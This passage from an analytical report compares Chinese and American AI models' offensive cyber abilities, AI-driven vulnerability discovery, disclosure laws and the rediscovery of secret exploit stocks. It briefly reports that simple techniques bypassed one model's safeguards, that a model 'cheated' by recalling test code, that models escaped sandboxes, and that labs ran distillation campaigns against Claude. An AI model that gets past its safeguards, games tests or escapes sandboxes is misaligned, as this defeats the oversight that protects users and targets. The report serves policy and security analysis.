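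The gap on The Last Ones was smaller. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which Mythos Preview had first done in April. Kimi K3 was still much less reliable than the strongest closed models in July, which completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

### GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek, August to November 2026

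Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by the business news site KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in source code, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. Z.ai has an obvious interest in good scores, but it also published the ExploitBench result, where its model was well behind.

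CAISI, which assessed GLM-5.3 in September, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That comparison included American models available only to vetted users. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry combined cyber tests into a different index and put the same model six to seven months behind.

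Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. It competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if governments come to see open-weight models as dangerous, but it has no commercial reason to exaggerate how well a cheap rival does against its own restricted model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, which again gives a lag of about four months.

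On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for new vulnerabilities. Over a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

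Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI, found a much larger gap. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical test. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, and that it followed a progression Irregular had seen in closed models from GPT-5.2 onwards. Since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, this suggests a lag of up to eight months on long attacks.

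The Chinese models came close to the American ones or beat them in two smaller commercial tests. Vals AI, a model-evaluation company, built two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, met about 81 per cent of the goals and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. If the overall figures are plain averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, by about 78 per cent to 75. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

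A Security, an Israeli firm, published the other test on 23 November. It ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI inside its own hacking system, which has four AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek's model found 93 per cent of the planted web vulnerabilities in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run. Each simulated site had 14 vulnerabilities, so the gap is one vulnerability. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, GLM-5.3 $10.49 and the closed models between $9.54 and $31.85, excluding some of the system's other costs. A Security sells a hacking system, so it gains from showing that the system works well with a cheap model. The most expensive closed model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also no longer OpenAI's best.

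### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. Moving through a simulated company mostly takes known techniques, such as trying a stolen password on the next machine. To exploit a modern browser, a model must work out how a complicated program arranges its memory and defeat several protections in the right order. Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step network attack but failed on all 41 browser flaws. The Chinese models looked best in A Security's test of web vulnerabilities, many of which need neither long planning nor the kind of work a browser exploit requires. Attack length also matters. In the Vals test, DeepSeek's model fell behind in the scenario with two networks.

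The software around the model also affects the score. A Security's system gave each model a list of 100 leads to follow, which did part of the work of deciding where to look. This helps a weaker model more than one that could have found the leads itself. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. A state with good engineers might make up for part of its lag by building such software, though the leading state could do the same.

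A third reason is that AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models so, as with Zero Energy, the results show what a government could do with the developers' cooperation. A criminal has to choose between the public version of a closed model and an open-weight model that refuses very little, and may find the open-weight model more useful even where it is less capable.

Familiarity with the test material can also inflate a model's score. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, Help Net Security reports. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memory does not by itself explain why one side scores higher. But a model that compares a program with a remembered clean copy may do worse on a foreign ministry's private software.

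The government estimates of the lag deserve the most weight because they are based on many tasks and the same tests for both sides. They support a lag of about four months on short tasks and up to seven months on long attacks. The commercial results show that there may be no lag on some ordinary work.

### From months to task length

If the cyber time horizon doubles every D months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/D) times as long as that of a follower L months behind.

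| Lag | Factor if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Factor if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 |

At AISI's more recent doubling time of 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means the leader's model can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's model completes ten-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, the follower's has the same success rate on tasks of about three and a half to five and a half hours.

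Whether this gap has narrowed depends on how fast models were improving in 2025. If the horizon was doubling every eight months, the old lag of six to ten months meant a 1.7- to 2.4-fold difference in horizon, and the gap in ability has stayed about the same or grown slightly even though the lag is shorter. But AISI's faster trend begins in late 2024, and if it already applied to the models of 2025, the difference has fallen from 2.4–4.4-fold to 1.8–2.8-fold. The dominance view implies that the leader should pull steadily away, and neither estimate shows this.

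A larger token budget could make up for a twofold or threefold gap in horizon. When Lyptus increased the budget fivefold, one model's horizon grew by a factor of 3.4. A follower whose model costs a fraction of the leader's could more easily afford the extra tokens, but they would help only if its model can do the task at all.

### When a small gap crosses a threshold

An average factor can hide the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding. Exploit writing had such a threshold in spring 2026. In the Anthropic post *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called Mythos Preview a "step-change" because it could turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Mythos Preview Surpasses SCONE-bench Results in Smart Contract Exploitation* reports that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 browser flaws,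 while the next best model managed 2. No plausible difference in task length would have predicted a gap that large.

Past the threshold, even a low success rate is useful, because an attacker can keep trying in private until an exploit works. GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12 per cent of its attempts. If attempts were independent, ten tries at a flaw would have nearly a three in four chance of producing at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same flaws, but repeated attempts are still affordable at a few dollars each.

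A lag of a few months can matter a great deal while only one side is past the threshold. GLM-5.3 crossed it only about four months after Mythos Preview, and once the weights were public, in late August or soon after, anyone with enough computing power could use the ability. Those months would have been decisive only if the United States had used Mythos Preview's exploits to gain access to a rival's important networks before the autumn.

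By then, the leader may have crossed another threshold. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of Irregular's scenarios when GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter, and no open-weight model has solved Zero Energy in a public test. A state could therefore hold a series of short leads, each in a harder kind of attack. It would keep an edge against the best-defended targets, while its rivals gained the means to attack all the others.

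### What shortens a lead

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can then skip much of the trial and error that produced the stronger model.

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of attacks on its service over the previous eight months, including attempts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts it called fraudulent. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on its replies. Alibaba did not immediately respond to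 a request for comment. The numbers come only from Anthropic, which wants to stop the practice and knows more about its own traffic than outsiders do.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general programming but see few exploits. That fits Kimi K3's failure on the browser flaws. If this explanation is right, restricting the most dangerous abilities protects a lead in them for a time, even when a rival copies everything else.

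A lead in models may not last long, judging by GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the further training that developers give a finished base model. Z.ai writes that as it increased this training, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. The two models came out two months apart. This shows that a follower can gain a lot of exploit skill without building a new base model, though Z.ai may have used distilled data in the training.

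Published methods and tools make this easier. ExploitBench, a public test that automatically scores each stage of an exploit, can also serve as training material. Open weights spread the results further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which allows anyone, including other laboratories, to modify it and build on it.

Theft of the weights would shorten a lead most abruptly. A thief gets the model itself, including abilities that the leader's service hides, and can remove the safeguards, whereas distillation imperfectly copies only what the service makes available. The lag would fall to zero on the day of the theft and would grow again only when the leader trained a better model. The test results for Chinese models can all be explained without theft, since every one of these models trails the newest American models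 in some important respect.

### What could lengthen it

A shortage of computing power could slow a follower both in training a model and in running many copies of it against many targets. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives that model's size as 750 billion parameters, far too large for an ordinary computer. American export controls aim to limit China's supply of advanced chips, but Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. The low prices of DeepSeek's models also suggest that a limited number of chips can support many attacks, although a company competing for customers may set prices below its costs.

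The leading companies can also keep their best models to themselves or share them with only a few partners. This stops rivals from distilling the models, but it also stops defenders outside the group from using them. Mediafax reports, for example, that on 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers only.

Secrecy also makes the published lag a poor guide to the real one, because evaluators count from release dates. The real lead is the gap between the releases, plus the time the leader had its model before release, minus the time the follower had its own. If the releases are four months apart, and the leader had its model for three months before release and the follower for two weeks, the real lead is six and a half months. With task length doubling every 4.7 months, this raises the leader's advantage in task length from a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. Outsiders rarely know these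 internal periods, and they could be longer for a Chinese laboratory than for an American one. At first only the company has the model, so the extra months add to a state's lead in cyber operations only if the state's own hackers can use it during that time.

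## Who finds software flaws with AI

A state whose companies have the best models still has to use them to break into its rivals' systems, which starts with finding flaws in the software those systems run. Nearly all the published discoveries come from companies and universities. How much these discoveries help a state depends on whether its intelligence agencies can match them in secret, and on how many privately discovered flaws the agencies learn about before a fix is released.

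### From reading code to a confirmed flaw

Take a program that displays pictures. A search for flaws in it has five steps.

1. Read the code to find where outside data enters. Here, each picture file states its own width.
2. Propose a flaw. Perhaps the program reserves memory for the stated width but copies in however many pixels the file contains, so that a false width would make it overwrite neighbouring memory.
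3. Test the idea by making such a file and opening it.
4. Confirm that the crash is repeatable, that it comes from the suspected flaw and that an attacker could cause it in normal use.
5. Propose a fix, then check that the file no longer does harm and that ordinary pictures still open.

Fuzzing mostly skips the first two steps. A fuzzer changes its inputs at random and builds on those that reach new parts of the program. This takes little effort, and every crash is evidence that something is wrong. But a fuzzer has no information about what the program is meant to do, so it would miss a flaw that causes no crash, such as one that lets a shop customer read another customer's order. It also works poorly when the program accepts only inputs in a strict format, such as correctly compressed files.

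Language models changed the first two steps most. A model can read the code, work out what the programmer intended and look for places where the program does something else. It can then write a valid compressed file to test for a suspected flaw, and draft the fix. Confirming flaws has changed less, because models often propose ones that do not exist.

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has a tool that follows this pattern. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that one AI agent maps the code and a human checks the map. Other agents find the entry points, gather related code and propose flaws, and several more judge each proposal. A consultant then reproduces every finding they accept. During one investigation into stolen company code, the tool found over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. In ten months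 it produced tens of thousands of findings but only 12 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The CVE count understates the tool's success because flaws in a company's private code rarely get an entry.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested automated flaw-finding before and after language models became useful. *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (DARPA, 2016) describes the final of the first contest, in which seven machines competed for almost ten hours without human help. Each had to find and fix flaws in programs it had never seen while exploiting the same flaws in its opponents' copies. Mayhem, built by a Pittsburgh team, won $2 million even though it crashed more than halfway through. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that Mayhem used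 symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would make the program follow each path. Mayhem came last when it played against human teams later that week. The programs were also artificial, and *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the second contest, describes the first as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture.

The AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) used real open-source software, in which the organisers planted most of the flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the competitors' code and DARPA's records. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. An input that triggered a flaw earned up to two points and a working fix up to six, because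 a fix saves developers more effort. Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung researchers, won $4 million with 393 points. Trail of Bits, a small New York security company, came second with 219, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, came third with 211. Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from having a more reliable system, since several rival systems stopped working partway through.

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that all seven teams together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and fixed 43 (61 per cent). DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the shares to 86 and 68 per cent, as an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains. In one place DARPA gives the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found, but that share is 80 per cent (43 of 54). At the semifinal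 a year earlier, the competing teams together found 22 planted flaws (37 per cent) and fixed 15 (25 per cent), according to DARPA (2024).

DARPA's figure of $152 per task is the average cost of one scored success, which could be a triggering input, a fix, a correct verdict on a bug report or a bundle of these. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 distinct flaws gives a much higher figure of about $6,600 per flaw, although a single efficient team would pay less because the teams often found the same flaws.

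Zhang and colleagues also found that fuzzing alone detected 34 of the 63 planted flaws in laboratory conditions. It detected 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of those were in tasks that pointed to a recent change in the code, so the models were strongest when the task indicated roughly where to look.

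The fixes were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave two general AI repair tools the planted flaws and had experts check every fix that passed the automatic tests. The experts judged 38 to 46 per cent of these fixes wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two leading teams had error rates of 16 to 21 per cent.

The software was real, so the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of which the teams had patched. DARPA then paid the finalists to keep looking, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more by March 2026.

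### Finds in real software

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found its first unknown, exploitable memory flaw in 2024, in the database program SQLite. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software, ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports. Developers had already fuzzed that code several times, according to TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats*, and they fixed the flaw the same day. In July 2025, Big Sleep helped to identify another SQLite flaw that, according to Google Cloud, was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that the agent's first batch of findings included twenty flaws, in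 programs such as the video tool FFmpeg.

Google now runs such agents on its Chrome browser every day. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes one agent that writes several possible fixes, a second that picks the best and a third that writes tests, before a human looks at the result. In May 2026 the system stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. The 1,072 fixes are a total for Chrome, not a count of the flaws Big Sleep found.

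XBOW, a company whose AI system attacks websites to find flaws, reached first place in June 2025 on the US ranking of HackerOne, a marketplace where companies pay for reports of flaws. By XBOW's own count, it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Recipients had fixed the flaws in about 130, accepted roughly 300 more, and marked over 400 as duplicates or merely informative.

The security company AISLE has a smaller but more impressive record, because it searched OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic and is one of the most carefully examined programs in the world. In January 2026 OpenSSL's maintainers announced twelve zero-days, and AISLE's system had found all of them. It had also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received CVE numbers for 2025, according to the company's account in Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. The maintainers confirmed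 all twelve zero-days, but rated only one as high severity and ten as low.

Claude Mythos Preview has by far the largest published count of software flaws found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for sharing the model with selected defenders, reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's number is stronger evidence than the partners' total because Mozilla judged the flaws worth fixing.

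Anthropic has also run its own search for flaws in open-source software. It keeps a public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026). By November, the dashboard covered other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
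| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2 per cent figure is based on the judgement of firms that Anthropic hired. It is less clear how many of the reported flaws the maintainers accepted as real, because "acknowledged" means only that they replied. They had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws by November, so they accepted at least that share, and possibly more, since repairs take time. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and warns that some may be false alarms.

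The firms reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and the rest may be worse. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) cites the security company Echo, which doubts that Anthropic chose the early sample at random. The article also reports that Mythos rated eight of the 27 flaws with CVE numbers as critical, but only one of the eight kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' review. In one case, the attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, a requirement that would have been hard to determine from the source code.

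Two well-known critics doubted the results in the spring. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who created the file-transfer tool curl, called the excitement mostly marketing. Mythos had found one minor flaw in curl, and he saw no evidence that it did much better than earlier tools. But curl is a hard test because so many people and programs have already searched it for flaws.

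Schneier's objection has lost some of its force since then. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) still counted more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202), but two months later the number of fixes had tripled. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes an October search of 25 projects that led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding flaws.

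Google's threat researchers compared flaws that AI had probably found with all others published from January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that half of the AI finds let an attacker run code remotely, against 26 per cent of the others. Google rated 39 per cent of the AI finds as low risk, against 69 per cent of the others. It attributes much of this to the people directing the tools, who tend to point them at important code. The share rated above medium risk was about 3 per cent in both groups.

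### Companies and intelligence agencies

These results have led some to claim that AI companies now find flaws better than intelligence agencies do. No agency has published anything comparable to 5,000 reported vulnerabilities in a year. The skilled people are also largely outside government. DARPA drew its finalists from universities and security companies, and about 94 per cent of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google had also given every team free credits.

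The cost of computing power supports the same conclusion. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, estimate that the cost of leading AI systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, a pace few public budgets could match. Some critics of Mythos think its success owes more to enormous computing power and long automated searches than to better reasoning, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities*. If they are right, an agency could copy the method but would still have to pay for the computers.

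Governments also use the companies' models. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that tests of Mythos found flaws in classified American systems. If the government's own tools had found those flaws earlier, it would have had every reason to repair them. This is the best public evidence that a company's model adds to an agency's own capabilities, though a government that protects its own systems badly can still be very good at breaking into others.

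The main weakness of the claim is that agencies keep their successes secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agency has an excellent system for finding flaws. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published them, but the public learned of this only in 1997.

Agencies also need a few exploits that work every time on the exact version a target uses, without crashing it or alerting anyone, rather than a long list of flaws. Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities published in 2026. Mythos Preview turned known crashes in Firefox's code engine into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, but Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who gets that far. A spy would have to defeat the sandbox as well. Agencies may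 also hold stolen source code, copies of rare equipment and years of knowledge about one ministry's network, which a company searching public code lacks.

The companies therefore probably lead in finding large numbers of flaws in public code, but it is unknown whether they lead in exploits against particular targets. The distinction between companies and governments matters less where a government can use its companies' models, because it can combine them with its own experts and secrets. The government can also try to keep the models from others. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide.

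### How private finds reach a state

A flaw that a company finds is useful to an agency only if the agency learns of it before targets install a fix. The agency can buy the flaw from a broker or contractor, receive it from a cooperative company, steal it or obtain it by law. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that process. Even allowing for duplicates, thousands of real flaws had probably not yet been reported, which would make Anthropic's records worth stealing.

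American law does not generally require companies to report the flaws they find to the government. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in 2017, covers flaws that the government itself has found or acquired. An agency that learns of a flaw that is not publicly known submits it, and other agencies can claim an interest. Representatives of the intelligence, military, law-enforcement and civilian departments then weigh the flaw's value for spying or military operations against how widely Americans use the software and how much damage an attack could do. They also consider whether someone else is likely to find the flaw. If they cannot agree, a board votes to tell the software's maker or to keep the flaw secret for now, and it later reviews flaws kept secret.

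The rules favour disclosure but have gaps. Agreements with a seller or a foreign partner can keep a flaw out of the process. For example, an agency that buys an exploit may have promised the seller never to reveal the flaw. The process also relies on a committee that debates flaws individually and could not handle thousands from an AI system. The US intelligence director's office reported 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year.

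Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies that provide software or network equipment in China to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, usually long before a fix exists. Researchers may not publish details of a flaw before it is fixed without special permission. They also may not give those details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports sent to the ministry also reach bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. It is not publicly known how many of the reported flaws hackers then use.

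Chinese authorities have shown that they expect to be told about flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told it about the flaw. The rule could also apply to flaws found by foreign AI. If an American company reports a flaw to a maker that operates in China, the maker may have to pass it to the ministry within two days.

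Hacking contests are a second route by which software flaws reach the Chinese state. Chinese teams used to win large prizes at Pwn2Own, an international contest whose organisers pass the winning exploits to the software's makers. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped researchers from attending such contests abroad, and the Tianfu Cup began in China that November. Its top prize went to an exploit that took over an iPhone through a web page. According to a 2021 investigation by MIT Technology Review, hackers working for the Chinese state used the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in the two months before Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019.

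## How rediscovery erodes secret stocks of flaws

The iPhone exploit from the Tianfu Cup was useful for only about two months. An agency that wants an exploit to last longer has to hide the flaw from the software's maker and hope that nobody else reports it.

Agencies take this risk because some targets install every fix promptly, so exploits for known flaws do not work on them. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft software. An agency also cannot predict when it will need to enter a network, so it keeps a stock of exploits ready, ideally with a spare or two for each important target.

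Rediscovery occurs when someone independently finds a vulnerability that another party already holds in secret. If a researcher rediscovers a flaw and reports it, the software's maker publishes a fix, and exploits that rely on the flaw stop working on every machine that installs the fix. If a rival agency finds the flaw and keeps quiet, the exploits still work, but the rival can protect its own systems and use the flaw against the original holder's country.

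### Two estimates from 2017

The best public data on a stock like a government agency's come from a RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which examined 207 exploits that an anonymous private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had since made each flaw public. They then estimated a survival curve for the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were clearly either still secret or public. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients outlive the study.

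The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. That figure involves some extrapolation, because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended. The median life, which needs no extrapolation, was 5.07 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature, such as the operating system or the type of flaw, that reliably predicted a long life, though their sample may have been too small to show one.

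They also calculated that in a typical year, other people discovered and published 5.76 per cent of the stock. This figure does not fit the survival curve well. At that rate, exploits would last about 17 years on average, and about three-quarters would remain after five years, whereas the curve shows about half. The method probably explains part of the difference. The 5.76 per cent is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, so a few years of heavy losses hardly affect it. It also seems to include exploits for code that had since been rewritten, which the survival analysis left out. The survival curve implies a loss of about 13 per cent a year, which is probably the better guide for flaws in current software.

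Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often different people reported the same flaw to its maker. Their data covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four open-source projects. Of these flaws, 12.7 per cent had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, 10.8 for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android. These are the corrected figures from October 2017, as the July version wrongly counted some duplicates that Google's testing system generated automatically.

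The two samples contain different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from professionals building exploits for operations, mostly against closed-source software. Herr and colleagues counted any serious reported flaw, including easy ones that several people were likely to notice. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for flaw-finders, gave them figures that fit this explanation. Duplicates made up 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent of the next grade down.

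The studies also measured different things. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one private group already knew about, whereas Herr and colleagues counted rediscovery by any two parties. Their count for each flaw stops when the maker publishes a fix, since few people report a flaw after that. Most of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android came within about a month, and more might have followed if the flaws had gone unfixed for a year.

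Neither study shows how often two rival agencies hold the same flaw. Herr and colleagues found one hint in the hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Someone else had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, but five is far too few to estimate a rate.

### How fast a stock shrinks

Suppose that other people find and report a constant share c of an agency's stock each year. The share that survives for t years is then

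S(t) = (1 − c)^t

| Annual rediscovery rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Time until half is gone | New exploits needed each year to keep a stock of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's typical year) | 94% | 75% | 11.8 years | about 6 |
| 13% (RAND's survival curve) | 87% | 50% | 5.0 years | 13 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 3.1 years | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 1 year | 50 |

At the lowest rediscovery rate, an agency can build a stock over a decade and lose little of it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if flaws last long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process would seldom vote to disclose the flaws the NSA holds, even if it worked as intended. At 50 per cent a year, an agency has to replace half its stock annually. Replacing that many may be feasible if it can find enough new flaws, because RAND's group needed a median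 of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

The formula does not account for the many exploits that combine two or more flaws and fail if the maker fixes any of them. If an exploit needs three flaws and each has a 20 per cent chance of rediscovery, it has only a 51 per cent chance of surviving the year (0.8³), unless the agency can replace a lost flaw with another. The formula also ignores the fact that losses come in clusters. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw in a piece of code becomes public, other people rush to search the same code.

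Makers can also remove a flaw by accident when they rewrite a program. RAND's data do not support the researchers' view that this ended more exploits than rediscovery did. Rewriting had removed the flaws behind 21 of the 207 exploits, while other people had found and published those behind 75. Other people tend to find the easy flaws first, so the agency's remaining flaws should last longer than the formula predicts.

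### Sparse or dense

AI's effect on these rates depends partly on how many flaws there are. Ablon and Bogart cite opposing views from 2014. The security expert Dan Geer thought flaws were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market in them, while Schneier thought they were plentiful. If flaws are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the supply, and two people searching the same program will often find the same flaw. If they are plentiful, searchers seldom find the same ones, and a fix gives little protection because an attacker can find another.

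RAND's low rediscovery rates seem to support Schneier. But as Ablon and Bogart point out, rates would also be low if flaws were few and very hard to find. If a stock is safe only because people cannot find its flaws, AI that can find them will expose it.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose two scans of a program each find 100 flaws, and 50 appear in both. The second scan found half of the first scan's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at around 200. If only 10 appeared in both, the total would be around 1,000. The true number is usually higher, because both scans tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

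### What repeated AI scans show

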